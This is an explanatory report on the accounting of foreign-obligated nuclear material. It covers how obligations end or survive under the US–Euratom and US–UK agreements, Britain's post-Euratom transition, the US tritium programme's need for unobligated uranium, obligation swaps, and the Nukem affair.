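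The agencies have since acted on both points, and GAO lists the recommendations as implemented:

- In September 2017, NNSA created a report on the status of obligations at each facility. Staff use it every month to check inventories and balances, and can also use it to look for negative balances at other times.
- In May 2018, the NRC published language telling plants to take special care to avoid negative balances. It revised this in August 2020.
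- In June 2019, NNSA told GAO that it was contacting the plants with large obligated inventories and preparing a handbook on obligation accounting, due in 2020.

The NRC acknowledges that reporting delays can make a balance temporarily negative, but NMMSS cannot reconcile a plant's accounts for the period until its foreign obligations balance. If NMMSS had applied this rule in 2006, the plant with the 18-month negative balance would have had to fix the error before completing its first reconciliation. The rule still allows a plant to run a negative balance between reconciliations, which may be up to a year apart.

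The NRC language that GAO describes as regulations seems, from its dates, to be in the NRC's reporting instructions. These are part of a series of publications that cannot set legally binding requirements on their own. This may not matter much in practice, because NRC regulations require plants to follow the instructions when they report transactions.

NNSA's response to the second recommendation was less complete. GAO had asked for a warning about the national stock of unobligated LEU, but NNSA produced a monthly report on obligations at individual facilities. GAO accepted the report based largely on a senior NNSA official's account. Staff can use it to spot a facility in difficulty, but in describing the report, GAO does not mention a threshold for the national stock or an automatic alert when the stock falls too low.

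## Ending an obligation, and keeping it when an agreement ends

Plants keep reporting material as obligated until the obligation is removed, which for some uranium may not happen for centuries. Nuclear cooperation agreements usually run for a fixed term, most often thirty years. Negotiators therefore need rules for releasing a particular quantity of material from its obligation, and for what continues after the agreement ends.

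### How a flag comes off

Fission in a reactor ends the obligation on the uranium it uses up, but not on the uranium and plutonium left in the spent fuel.

The table gives examples from two agreements of wording that covers the other cases. The first is Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* with the United States, in force since April 1996. The second is the agreement Britain and the United States signed in May 2018, whose text is in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018).

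| | US–Euratom, Article 5.2 | US–UK, Agreed Minute, section 1.D |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer abroad | "retransferred beyond the jurisdiction of the receiving Party" | "transferred beyond the territory of the receiving Party", in line with the agreement, and no longer under its control |
| No further use | "no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant" to international safeguards | "no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant" to safeguards |
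| Cannot be recovered | "practically irrecoverable" | No separate test |
| Any other reason | None | "otherwise agreed in writing by the Parties" |
| Who decides | Left to the administrative arrangement | Both governments, in writing, for unusable material |

Under the British agreement, Britain can write off an unusable residue only if the United States agrees in writing. A transfer abroad releases material from the agreement only if the transfer complied with it, so smuggled uranium would in principle stay on Britain's account. The Euratom text leaves such questions to a confidential document.

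Most obligated material is far from meeting the tests for unusable or irrecoverable material, because an enrichment plant can process tails again and spent fuel contains plutonium. The Euratom agreement lists final disposal of irradiated material among the activities it covers, so burying spent fuel would not by itself end the obligation. The tests seem better suited to small residues, such as uranium dispersed in process waste.

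Transferring obligated material with the supplier's consent is the more practical way to clear a balance. In May, the Department of Energy (2025) gave notice of a proposal to send US-obligated material from Australia to France for reprocessing. Once the material reached France, Australia's obligations for it under its agreement with the United States would end, and Euratom would take on obligations under its own agreement with the United States.

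Kerr and Nikitin explain that for a transfer to a third country for reprocessing, US law requires the energy secretary to publish a finding that the transfer will not harm US security and to send two congressional committees a report with the reasons. Except in an emergency, Congress must then be in session for 15 days before the approval can take effect.

For more routine transfers, the parties to the Euratom agreement exchange lists of approved countries. They also try to get each listed country to confirm that it will treat the material it receives as subject to that country's agreement with the original supplier. A country can go on the list before it has confirmed this, so uranium could leave the European balance before the receiving government has promised to add it to its own. This risk is probably small for US-obligated material, because every listed country must already have a cooperation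 agreement with the United States.

### What continues after an agreement ends

American agreements differ in how they renew or end. According to Kerr and Nikitin, those with Australia, Canada and Switzerland renew automatically every five years after the first term. The one with Japan completed its first term in July 2018 and continues until one side ends it. The agreements with Ukraine and Kazakhstan expire in May and November 2029 and have no renewal terms, so continuing them would require new agreements and another review by Congress.

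US law requires each agreement to guarantee that safeguards on transferred material continue in perpetuity. The negotiators have more freedom over how long the other conditions last, and the Euratom and British agreements differ considerably:

| Condition or procedure | US–Euratom | US–UK |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Continues (Article 6) | Continues (Article 10) |
| Peaceful use | Continues (Article 7) | Continues (Article 9) |
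| Consent to retransfer | Continues (Article 8.1(C)) | Continues (Article 6) |
| Physical protection | Continues (Article 11) | Continues (Article 8) |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | To be settled afterwards (Articles 8.1(A) and 8.2) | Continues (Article 7) |
| Storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium | To be settled afterwards (Article 8.3) | Continues (Article 5) |
| Right to demand return | Limited (Article 13) | Not on the list of surviving articles (Article 19) |
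| Administrative arrangement | Not on the list (Article 16) | Not on the list (Article 18) |
| Regular consultation | Not on the list (Article 12) | Not on the list (Article 16) |

Under the British agreement, the surviving conditions apply as long as any material, equipment or other item subject to them remains in either country or under its control. The governments can end them earlier by agreeing in writing that the items are unusable or, for material, practically irrecoverable. The conditions also cover plutonium made from the original uranium.

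The Euratom agreement gives no end date for the conditions that continue automatically. For the others, it sets a procedure:

1. Within a month of a notice of termination, the parties start consultations on which further rights should continue.
2. If they cannot agree, the conditions on enrichment, reprocessing and storage, and the right of return, continue for a quantity of material equivalent to the stock inherited from earlier agreements in 1996. They apply only as far as those earlier agreements did.
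3. Three arbitrators decide what happens to the rest, under international law.
4. If the arbitrators decide that the further rights lapse, either party may demand the return of the material concerned.

The whole agreement stays in force until the parties or the arbitrators reach a decision, even if the notice period has run out, so neither side can escape the conditions on reprocessing just by giving notice and waiting.

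The second step depends heavily on old records. Reactors have probably used much of the uranium on the 1996 list, but the agreement refers to an equivalent quantity, so the conditions can apply to other material. The parties would need to know what material was on the list and which earlier agreement covered it. That material came under six sets of rules, because the 1996 agreement replaced Euratom's older arrangements with the United States and separate American agreements with Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

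### Demanding the material back

A supplier can demand its material back only after certain serious events. Under the Euratom agreement, for example, it can do so if an IAEA safeguards agreement ends without an equivalent replacement, or if a member state that is not a recognised weapon state sets off a nuclear explosion. For France, an explosion counts only if it uses something supplied under the agreement. Euratom has the same right to demand material back from the United States.

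Other violations have weaker consequences. If a country used American-flagged uranium as fuel for a military reactor, it would break the peaceful-use clause, and the United States could stop cooperating or end the agreement, but it could not demand the uranium back on that ground alone. The British agreement makes the same distinction. Australia's policy appears broader, since DFAT writes that Australia's agreements provide for the removal of obligated material after a breach.

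A supplier with the right to take material back must go through several steps before using that right. Under the Euratom agreement, the parties first consult, consider whether the breach was deliberate and allow time to correct it. They must also consider the effect on fuel supply, including time to find replacements. They then decide together how much material to return. Before removing the material, the supplier pays its market value and the costs that removal causes. The British agreement also requires compensation at market value, but only after removal.

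Some returns are still easy after material has been mixed. If a plant holds 10.85 tonnes of LEU, of which 4.34 tonnes is obligated to the supplier, the supplier can take any 4.34 tonnes that matches the material it is owed.

Irradiation makes the problem much harder. Suppose a fabrication plant puts the 10.85 tonnes into 25 fuel assemblies, and the spent fuel contains 108 kg of plutonium, an average of 4.3 kg per assembly. The supplier's 40% share is about 43 kg of plutonium and the same share of the remaining uranium. Ten average assemblies would contain the right amounts. But reactors do not irradiate every assembly equally, and if the ten that the recipient offers contain only 3.5 kg of plutonium each, the supplier gets 35 kg. Recovering exactly 43 kg would require reprocessing the fuel, which separates the plutonium and so could make a proliferation crisis worse.

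The supplier also needs somewhere to store ten radioactive fuel assemblies. Congress has a procedure for reviewing plans to store foreign spent fuel in the United States, which suggests that lawmakers expected objections. The right of return also applies to equipment, which the Euratom agreement defines as "any reactor as a complete unit", but a whole reactor is unlikely to be shipped back to the United States.

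Several suppliers may have a claim on the same fuel, but only one of them can take it. Under the Euratom agreement, the parties should try to avoid difficulties from overlapping obligations and should promote multilateral consultations, but the agreement does not rank the claims.

Cutting off future supply is easier than getting material back. US law requires the government to stop nuclear exports to a non-weapon state that explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards, unless the president grants a waiver. In the Euratom agreement, both sides said it was "extremely unlikely" that anyone would trigger the article containing the right of return. That right may be mainly useful as a deterrent, and as a bargaining position if something goes wrong.

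The right can also end before the promises it supports. Either government can end the British agreement with a year's notice, and the right is not on the agreement's list of surviving articles. Britain would still have to use the material peacefully, but on the agreement's wording, the United States would no longer have an express right to take it back.

### The US–Euratom agreement in April 2026

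The agreement with Euratom took effect on 12 April 1996, and its thirty-year term ended on 12 April 2026. Under Article 14, it "shall continue in force thereafter for additional periods of five years each", without anyone having to sign anything. To end the agreement in April 2026, a party had to give six months' written notice, by about 12 October 2025.

Under the treaty text, the agreement continues by default. Some summaries make the renewal sound less certain. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, says the agreement "may be extended", which suggests that extending it requires a decision.

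Official American evidence also suggests that the Euratom agreement renewed automatically. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy listed the April 2026 date "with rolling 5-year extensions". Kerr and Nikitin's survey, updated on 3 September 2026, still includes Euratom in its table of agreements, with automatic renewals and no mention of a termination notice.

They do not state outright that the agreement was renewed, and their expiry column still gives 12 April 2026. But the same column gives May 2021 for Morocco and June 2023 for Turkey, whose agreements also renew automatically, so it evidently shows when the first term ends. The agreement is therefore almost certainly in its first five-year extension, which runs to 12 April 2031. To end it on that date, a party must give notice by about October 2030.

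A notice in 2025 might not have ended the agreement on time, because the agreement would have stayed in force until the parties or arbitrators settled which conditions continued. Nothing should have changed for a plant in the EU on 12 April 2026, including the flags on its uranium.

### How Britain took over its flagged stocks

Britain's departure from Euratom was a harder case because the US–Euratom agreement stayed in force but no longer covered Britain, which held some of the uranium.

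Britain's departure from Euratom was about to take American-flagged uranium at a British plant out of Euratom's jurisdiction, although nobody had moved it. When a country joins Euratom, the terms of the US-Euratom agreement replace any supply agreement that country already has with the United States, but the agreement has no matching rule for a country that leaves. The survival clause did not clearly cover this case either, because it applies when the agreement ends or a party suspends it.

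The two governments solved this with an opening inventory. Under Article 13 of their new agreement, they would jointly list the material and equipment the agreement would cover. They would then treat everything on the list, including uranium that had arrived decades earlier, as if one country had transferred it to the other under the new agreement.

Suppose Euratom's accounts contained 1,000 tonnes of American-obligated LEU, of which 120 tonnes was in Britain. When the new agreement took effect, the American balance with Euratom would fall to 880 tonnes and a British balance would open at 120 tonnes. If the British list contained only 115 tonnes, five tonnes would disappear from the American accounts. The joint list gives both governments a chance to find such a gap, but to be sure the totals matched, they would also have to compare the list with the amount Euratom removed from its accounts.

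Pooled material would take more work, because the British authorities would need the operator's ledger to find out how much of it was American-obligated.

The opening inventory also covered material in the United States. American plants had recorded uranium from Britain under code 33, for Euratom, along with uranium from every other member state, so the code did not distinguish the material that now belonged in a British balance. The governments would have had to work out the amount from old shipment records or agree on a figure.

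Britain also had to replace Euratom, which kept the accounts and had applied safeguards at all British civil nuclear sites since 1973. According to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019), Britain needed a new computer system to track nuclear material, and its nuclear regulator had to recruit and train more inspectors. Britain planned to have the system running alongside Euratom's by the end of 2018 and to switch over to it in March 2019.

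That timetable would have left only a few months for parallel running, but a transition period delayed the change until 31 December 2020. The draft withdrawal agreement required Britain's system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage, and it transferred Euratom's safeguards equipment in Britain to British ownership.

Britain needed new agreements with the IAEA and with its main trading partners:

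| Partner | Why Britain needed a new agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Euratom was a party to the old safeguards agreement | Britain committed itself to a new one without Euratom |
| United States | Britain had relied on the US–Euratom agreement | Signed in May 2018, in force 31 December 2020 |
| Canada | Canada's conditions needed a direct treaty with Britain | In force 31 December 2020 |
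| Australia | Australia's Euratom agreement stopped covering Britain at the end of 2020 | Separate agreement with Britain |
| Euratom | Trade with the remaining members became trade between two jurisdictions | New cooperation agreement |

The agreement with Euratom, published in the Council of the European Union's *Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2021), was necessary because uranium crossing the Channel now moved from one safeguards system to another.

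The transfer also changed the terms on uranium that had not moved. Either side can leave the US–UK agreement at any time with a year's notice, whereas the Euratom agreement can end by notice only when a five-year period runs out. The US–UK agreement does not renew automatically, and the two governments must start discussing an extension at least two years before it expires in December 2050. However, its conditions on enrichment, reprocessing and storage continue after it ends, without any need for arbitration.

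Britain's case was relatively easy politically, because all the governments wanted nuclear trade to continue and had more than four years between the referendum and the changeover. A hostile departure, or one at short notice, would have been a much harder test of whether the flags could survive.

### Who keeps the accounts afterwards

A ban on military use can outlast an agreement without further action, but somebody has to keep updating the balance of obligated material because plants continue to process it.

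Neither agreement keeps all of its tracking provisions in force after it ends. The Euratom agreement's list of surviving articles leaves out the administrative arrangement, the rules on equivalence and proportionality, and the joint committee where the parties consult. The British agreement does better, because the article requiring each country to keep a system of accounting for transferred material survives. But the duty to send the other side an inventory on request is in a different article, which does not survive, so Britain would have no express duty to show its accounting records to the United States.

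A lawyer could reasonably argue that some record-keeping is implied, because a country must know how much obligated uranium it holds before it can ask for consent to export any. That argument supports keeping a domestic ledger better than it supports sending annual figures to a supplier.

The IAEA can fill only part of this gap. A surviving part of the British agreement requires each government, at the other's request, to let the agency provide information about how it is applying safeguards. If IAEA safeguards stop altogether, the supplier gains the right to require records and reports and to send its own inspectors. But while IAEA safeguards continue, the agency's figures alone would not identify the American share.

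An old balance can quickly become misleading. Suppose the last report before an agreement ends shows 100 tonnes of obligated LEU, and the recipient then uses all of it in reactors. If each tonne of fuel loses 55 kg of uranium and gains 10 kg of plutonium, the correct balance is 94.5 tonnes of uranium and one tonne of plutonium, but the supplier's last report shows no plutonium.

How much this matters depends on the country. The Euratom agreement recognises that the parties can meet their duties on safeguards, peaceful use and physical protection without specifically tracking plutonium that forms in equipment supplied from elsewhere. Omitting that tracking is reasonable in a non-weapon state, where the IAEA safeguards all the plutonium. The supplier would mainly lose the figures it needs to decide on retransfer, reprocessing and return.

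South Africa, which is no longer on the list of American agreements, may be a current example of the problem. Congress received the text of a proposed agreement in September 2022, but four years later Kerr and Nikitin still did not list one in force. US law requires perpetual safeguards, so any American-obligated fuel still in South Africa should remain under them. Whether the United States continues to receive a figure for that fuel depends on the terms of the old agreement and on whether officials in both countries keep exchanging the data.

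Losing the accounts would be more serious in a weapon state, because officials need an up-to-date balance to know how much uranium they must keep out of the military programme. If they stopped updating it, they could break a promise that outlasted the agreement without realising, and the supplier would have little chance of finding out.

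## Keeping obligated uranium out of weapons work: the US tritium case

The United States has to separate obligated from unobligated uranium every time it orders fuel for the reactors that make tritium for its nuclear weapons, because its own rules require that fuel to be free of foreign conditions. Most of the low-enriched uranium (LEU) in the country carries such conditions, and no American enrichment plant has produced any without them since 2013. Respecting suppliers' conditions has therefore become expensive for the United States, although no supplier could force it to comply.

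### How power reactors make tritium

Tritium, the form of hydrogen that boosts nuclear warheads, decays by about 5.5% a year, so the US government must regularly replace the tritium in its weapons. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2018), most of it came from government reactors at the Savannah River Site until the last one shut down in 1988 over safety concerns. For the next decade the Energy Department recycled tritium from dismantled warheads, but it could not do so indefinitely because that tritium was also decaying.

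In 1999 the department signed an agreement with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, to make tritium in its power reactors. Production began in 2003 at one reactor, Watts Bar 1. TVA places rods containing a lithium compound in the core, where neutrons from the fuel turn some of the lithium into tritium. After about 18 months, TVA removes the rods and ships them to Savannah River, where workers extract the tritium.

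The uranium fuel generates electricity and never goes into a weapon, but the agreement requires all the fuel in the core to be unobligated while the tritium rods are there. NNSA, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons programme, must make sure TVA can get unobligated fuel and must pay any extra cost.

The rods leaked more tritium into the cooling water than their designers expected, so TVA had to limit how many it used at a time. NNSA concluded in 2015 that it would need a second reactor. TVA now uses two, which roughly doubles the demand for unobligated fuel.

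### The closure of Paducah

Unobligated fuel also needs unobligated processing. The United States still had a conversion plant that used American technology, but its last enrichment plant of that kind, at Paducah, stopped enriching uranium in May 2013. Paducah opened in the 1950s and used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium hexafluoride through a long series of filters and takes enormous amounts of electricity. The plant cost about $1.05 billion a year to run in 2009 and 2010, and its operator, USEC, could not compete with centrifuge plants.

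The Energy Department expected Paducah to close. In 2012 it transferred American tails to an energy company, which paid USEC to enrich them and agreed to sell most of the LEU to TVA. This kept Paducah open for about another year and produced enough fuel to run one tritium reactor for up to 15 years.

NNSA also looked at restarting the plant. In 2015 it estimated that this would cost $425 million to $797 million, plus $554 million to $1 billion for each year of operation. It also estimated that the plant would probably need major repairs after one to three years. By 2018 the equipment had deteriorated too far for a restart. The supply of unobligated LEU was limited to existing stocks and whatever the government could make by diluting weapons uranium.

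### Whether peaceful use rules out tritium

The URENCO plant in New Mexico was still enriching uranium, and URENCO had signed contracts in 2006 and 2010 to supply LEU for TVA's power reactors. But the Energy Department would not allow this LEU in a reactor that was making tritium, because of the conditions attached to the plant's European technology.

GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) examined whether the Washington Agreement forbids using URENCO's uranium to produce tritium for weapons. One clause limits "special nuclear material" produced with URENCO's technology to peaceful, non-explosive purposes, and another applies the same limit to special nuclear material produced from that material. The term covers enriched uranium and plutonium but not tritium. The agreement therefore clearly prohibits putting URENCO's uranium in a bomb, or using it to make plutonium for one, but it does not mention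 tritium.

GAO set out two possible readings:

- On the narrow reading, the agreement permits tritium production. If the first clause already banned every military use of the uranium, the second clause would be unnecessary. Its presence suggests that the negotiators meant to restrict only special nuclear material.
- On the broad reading, the first clause bans all military uses of the uranium, including as fuel for making tritium. The second clause only emphasises one of them.

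The narrow reading gives each clause a purpose, but it requires calling the production of a warhead ingredient a peaceful use of the fuel. The broad reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "peaceful", but its limits are unclear. GAO noted that it could arguably extend to electricity, so that uranium enriched with power from obligated fuel would itself be obligated. The Paducah enrichment plant avoided this problem because its power came from a coal-fired station.

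Two other agreements covered foreign enrichment technology for plants that companies were planning in the United States:

| Agreement | Technology | Position on tritium for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1992 | URENCO centrifuges in New Mexico | Not mentioned |
| Paris, 2011 | The same type of centrifuge, for a planned French-owned plant in Idaho | Not mentioned; nearly the same wording as the Washington Agreement |
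| SILEX, 1999 | Australian laser technology, for planned plants in North Carolina and Kentucky | Probably prohibited; the agreement covers by-products, which include tritium |

When the president sent the SILEX agreement to Congress in 1999, the accompanying message said that assurances to Australia ruled out tritium production. GAO found no similar public statement about the other two agreements.

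### Who disagreed, and what GAO asked for

URENCO held that the Washington Agreement did not stop TVA from using its LEU in a tritium reactor. According to a company legal memorandum, URENCO presented this view to the supervisory committee of the British, Dutch and German governments in July 2005. The committee confirmed that special nuclear material from the plant was for peaceful purposes only, but it placed no restriction on the TVA contract. This is the company's account, and the committee's failure to object is weaker evidence than a formal decision to allow tritium production.

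State Department officials replied that a private company's view carries no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments. They also argued that because the United States tells its partners they may not use American-obligated material to make tritium for weapons, it could not reasonably interpret similar promises more loosely when it was the recipient. They cited the agreement with India, which explicitly prohibits this use. GAO pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because the Indian agreement covers reactors, which can make tritium directly, while an enrichment plant only makes the fuel for such a reactor.

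The officials mainly worried that if the United States used foreign-obligated fuel for tritium, other countries could claim the right to do the same with American-obligated fuel, or ask for concessions on other conditions, such as physical protection.

The policy dated from a 1998 review by several government departments. The review accepted the use of a government-owned power reactor to make tritium, but advised fuelling it with uranium "unencumbered by peaceful use pledges" to keep civil and military nuclear work separate. It also assumed that such uranium was plentiful, which was no longer true after Paducah closed. GAO criticised the Energy Department for telling Congress that the agreements required unobligated fuel but explaining little of its reasoning. GAO asked for a new review that would either confirm the policy or commit the government to studying other sources of LEU.

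White House-led committees met several times between 2014 and 2016 and concluded that, under the agreements, neither the United States nor its partners could use obligated LEU to produce tritium. According to American planning documents, partners had repeatedly asked for assurances that their material would not be used this way. The online summary of GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) now lists the recommendation as implemented, because the committees' review confirmed the policy and called for a new American enrichment capability.

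NNSA had also considered loading a reactor with a mix of obligated and unobligated fuel, with the unobligated share matching the share of the reactor's work that went to tritium. This would have applied something like proportionality to what the fuel was used for. State Department officials objected that the plan still amounted to asking a foreign partner for material to help make weapons.

Another possibility was to get LEU from the United Kingdom under the 1958 US-UK defence agreement. State Department officials said the agreement did not rule this out, though NNSA officials thought the government was unlikely to pursue it. A supplier can therefore provide uranium for peaceful use under one treaty and military use under another.

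### Making the existing stock last longer

In May 2014 NNSA estimated that its unobligated fuel would last through 2027. In October 2015 it published a plan to extend this to between 2038 and 2041, at a cost of about $1.1 billion. The plan had four parts:

| Measure | How it helps | Estimated cost | Fuel gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book storage | Fuel suppliers hold unobligated LEU for TVA in a separate account | Confidential | Three more years of supply |
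| Obligation exchanges | TVA's suppliers acquire unobligated status for LEU they already hold | No specific cost | Depends on available stocks |
| First downblending programme | Dilutes 10.4 tonnes of surplus highly enriched uranium | $373 million | About 5 reactor reloads |
| Second downblending programme | Dilutes highly enriched uranium, mostly scrap | $770 million | About 10 reactor reloads |

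The government gets some of this money back, since the LEU is also valuable as power-reactor fuel. NNSA can sell the LEU to TVA or use it to offset what the agency owes TVA for making tritium.

Some surplus weapons uranium can't be downblended into fuel for tritium production. In 1994 the president pledged that 174 tonnes of highly enriched uranium would never again be used for any military purpose, including tritium production. No foreign supplier has placed conditions on this uranium, but the pledge restricts it in much the same way. A second declaration, in 2005, covered 200 tonnes and allowed tritium production.

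### The swaps made for tritium

In 2014 and 2015, three commercial plants that supplied fuel to TVA each made an obligation exchange to preserve unobligated LEU for Watts Bar 1. TVA and Energy Department officials told GAO they expected perhaps one or two more each year.

To see how such a swap helps, suppose a fuel plant holds 20 tonnes of unobligated LEU that is about to go into an ordinary power reactor. Another plant holds 20 tonnes of Australian-obligated LEU at the same enrichment, with no immediate use for it. The plants can exchange the obligations before the reactor loads its fuel:

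| | Without a swap | With a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded into the ordinary reactor | 20 tonnes, unobligated | 20 tonnes, Australian-obligated |
| Left at the second plant | 20 tonnes, Australian-obligated | 20 tonnes, unobligated |
| Available for making tritium | None | 20 tonnes |

The swap doesn't change the cylinders left at the second plant, but it lets TVA use them to fuel a tritium reactor, even if all the uranium in them came from an Australian mine. Australia's conditions still cover 20 tonnes of uranium, now in the ordinary reactor.

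The swap lets the holder choose which uranium to use for military purposes, but it does not increase the amount that is unobligated. Once TVA has used the 20 tonnes, it needs another 20 tonnes of unobligated LEU. If swaps could create unobligated uranium, the government would not need to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on downblending.

This is acceptable to a supplier concerned with how much material is under its conditions, but harder to explain for one that has told its public that its uranium will never help make nuclear weapons. Australia also requires an operational reason for each swap. A contract to deliver unobligated fuel would probably count as one, even though the contract in this case is meant to supply a weapons programme.

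The national database does not record why plants make a swap, so its records do not distinguish these three from swaps made for ordinary customers. NNSA officials said they would work with TVA to include the number of national security swaps in planning documents. Since 2015, Congress has required a regular plan that describes the swaps needed for national security.

### The plan for new enrichment

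GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that the United States probably has enough unobligated LEU, including weapons uranium set aside for downblending, to make tritium until the early 2040s. NNSA expects to finish the current downblending by 2027. It then plans to replace the stock with newly enriched uranium from three sources:

| Source | Planned start | Capacity, separative work units a year | Intended use |
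|---|---|---|---|
| Large centrifuges at Piketon, Ohio | 2030 | Up to about 100,000 | LEU for tritium |
| Pilot plant with small centrifuges at Erwin, Tennessee | 2035 | 50,000 | Possibly LEU for tritium at first; highly enriched uranium for the navy from about 2049 |
| Production plant with either or both types | Built in stages | About 1.5 million by the 2050s | LEU for tritium and feed for naval fuel |

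Keeping the new plants free of obligations means checking their parts as well as their uranium. The 16 large centrifuges already at Piketon produce obligated uranium because their rotors contain carbon fibre with peaceful-use restrictions. The operator, Centrus, chose this fibre because it was cheaper than unobligated fibre, and has since identified an American-owned supplier for future machines. An earlier design for the site included foreign equipment for feeding in and withdrawing uranium. The company planned to bypass that equipment when enriching uranium for national security, and the foreign government agreed to the plan.

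NNSA will also need uranium from American mines, although American reactors imported over 99% of their natural uranium in 2023. Obligations alone would let NNSA use the foreign uranium that arrives unobligated, but American law and policy restrict the use of imported uranium for national security.

### How much of the cost is due to the flags

NNSA estimates that its enriched uranium programme will cost $36.8 billion through 2052 and about $140 billion, in inflation-adjusted dollars, through 2105. The longer estimate covers the design and construction of the plants, their centrifuges, operation, decommissioning and the downblending due to end in 2027. It is preliminary and assumes that the full production plant uses only small centrifuges, the most expensive option NNSA considered. GAO did not assess its reliability.

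Much of this money is for naval fuel. NNSA expects to need about 1.7 million separative work units a year by the 2050s, 500,000 for tritium and 1.2 million for the reactors in submarines and aircraft carriers. Tritium accounts for about 29% of the planned capacity, but not necessarily 29% of the cost.

Even the tritium share is not entirely due to foreign conditions. State Department officials said a nuclear-weapon state should preferably not depend on a foreign company for its national security. NNSA officials added that running an enrichment industry helps the United States recognise secret enrichment programmes elsewhere. The government might have built some of this capacity even if URENCO's LEU had been unobligated.

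The measures in the 2015 plan are better evidence of what the flags cost. NNSA committed to spending about $1.1 billion, some of it recoverable, to avoid using LEU of a kind that TVA was already buying for its other reactors. It did so even though the governing agreement does not mention tritium and the manufacturer thought the fuel was allowed. The United States had its own reason to be strict, because it wants other countries to respect the conditions on American uranium. A supplier without that kind of reciprocal relationship with its buyer might have less influence.

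The government has not decided whether the same rule applies to the small, transportable reactors that the Defense Department wants for military bases. These reactors would supply the military with electricity rather than weapons material. If their fuel has to be unobligated, the current stock will run down somewhat faster.

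## What the accounts can and cannot assure a supplier

A supplier depends more on the accounts if its buyers do not have the interest in reciprocity that the United States has. Critics have argued since the 1980s that these accounts can be correct even when the supplier's uranium helps, directly or indirectly, to make weapons.

### The Nukem affair

In 1988 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* alleged that Euratom and Nukem, a large West German uranium broker, had set out to evade Australia's conditions by swapping flags. According to Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate*, the West German government had already suspended the licences of Nukem's transport subsidiary, Transnuklear, in a scandal over high-level waste, including plutonium, found in several thousand drums.

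There were also reports that nuclear material had gone from West Germany to Libya and Pakistan. In Hansard (1988), the record of the British parliament, a minister answered that the IAEA was satisfied no significant diversion had taken place. According to a later entry in Hansard (1988), Euratom's safeguards director told a German parliamentary inquiry in April about three cases in which holders had violated the declared purpose of their material. Neither entry concerns Australian uranium.

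John Kerin, the Australian minister responsible for energy, answered the claims that did. The table follows the summary published by the Parliament of Australia:

| Allegation | Kerin's reply |
|---|---|
| A swap avoided the need for Australia's consent to enrich uranium above 20% | The swap met the terms of the Australia–Euratom agreement; the highly enriched uranium was under US safeguards, and an equivalent quantity stayed under Australian ones |
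| Australia opposed such changes of label and required special approval, which Euratom and Nukem did not get | That policy covered swaps between jurisdictions, and this one took place within Euratom |
| Euratom laundered South African uranium by swapping labels | The agreement let Euratom buy South African or Namibian uranium and use it in internal swaps |
| Some swaps exchanged Australian-obligated uranium for "phantom" material | Nobody had substantiated this |

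A company could avoid the consent rule by swapping obligations. Suppose it holds 10 tonnes of natural uranium under Australian conditions and 10 tonnes under American ones. Enriching 10 tonnes to 90%, with tails at 0.25%, produces about 51 kg of highly enriched uranium. The company needs Australia's consent to enrich the Australian-obligated uranium to this level. If it exchanges the obligations first, it can enrich the same uranium under American conditions, and Australia still has 10 tonnes on its account.

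Kerin's reply is therefore sound on quantities, but it does not show that the 20% rule gave Australia much control. The rule applies only to flagged uranium, and a domestic swap lets the holder choose which uranium carries the flag. According to an official submission reproduced by the Parliament of Australia, nobody may use equivalence to get around safeguards meant to ensure peaceful use. But highly enriched uranium also has peaceful uses, such as fuel for research reactors, so a swap could get around the 20% rule without breaking this restriction on equivalence.

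The "phantom" claim was potentially the most serious. A swap with uranium that did not exist would remove Australia's conditions from real uranium and give Australia nothing in return. The two sides' reports could still match, so only a check of the second holder's stock would expose the swap.

Friends of the Earth Sydney made a broader claim to the Senate committee that later examined the affair. The group said that "actual atoms" of Australian uranium could and did enter French and British weapons production through equivalence and the Euratom pool. The authorities rejected this. The committee concluded that it would need much more evidence to call equivalence a loophole into military programmes or to recommend abandoning it.

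That was a reasonable conclusion on the evidence it had. But the accounts do not track individual atoms, so the campaigners could have been right about the atoms even if every balance was correct. A more useful test is whether a weapons programme ends up with more uranium than it would otherwise have had.

### Whether imports free a buyer's own uranium

A country with limited uranium and a weapons programme can burn imported uranium in its power reactors and keep its own for weapons. Every flag would be in the right place. Critics of Australian exports put this objection to a parliamentary inquiry, whose report is the House Standing Committee on Industry and Resources' *Australia's uranium*. (The American swaps for tritium fuel work in much the same way, within one country's stock.)

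How strong the objection is depends on what the buyer would do without the imports. Suppose a country's power reactors need 500 tonnes of uranium a year and its weapons programme wants 200. The country then starts importing 500 tonnes a year for the reactors:

| Domestic situation | Weapons programme without imports, tonnes | Weapons programme with imports, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Mines produce 600 tonnes; reactors have first call | 100 | 200 |
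| Mines produce 600 tonnes; weapons have first call | 200 | 200 |
| Mines produce 800 tonnes | 200 | 200 |

In all three cases, the supplier's account correctly shows 500 tonnes in civil use. The imports give the weapons programme more uranium only in the first case. In the second, they give the power reactors 100 tonnes more than they would have had, and in the third, the country already had enough for both.

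DFAT's position is that obligated uranium adds nothing to a military programme if the full quantity comes out of a shared plant for civil use. That answers the worry about mixing, but not the worry that imports free domestic uranium for weapons, because it takes the military's share of domestic uranium as given. A better defence is that most governments with nuclear weapons would supply their weapons programmes before their power reactors. Weapons also need little uranium compared with a fleet of reactors, as the 51 kg from 10 tonnes suggests. This defence rests on a judgement about the buyer's priorities, which the accounts cannot confirm.

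A supplier could meet the objection by requiring IAEA safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material. The uranium that imports free up would then be under safeguards too, and the country could not lawfully use it for weapons. Australia already requires this of non-weapon states. This requirement works only if inspectors can also find material and plants that a government has not declared. The House committee counted five countries that the IAEA had reported to the UN Security Council by 2007: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Iran. All five cases involved undeclared enrichment or plutonium separation. None of the five was eligible for Australian uranium, so their record is little evidence of how well the Australian accounts work.

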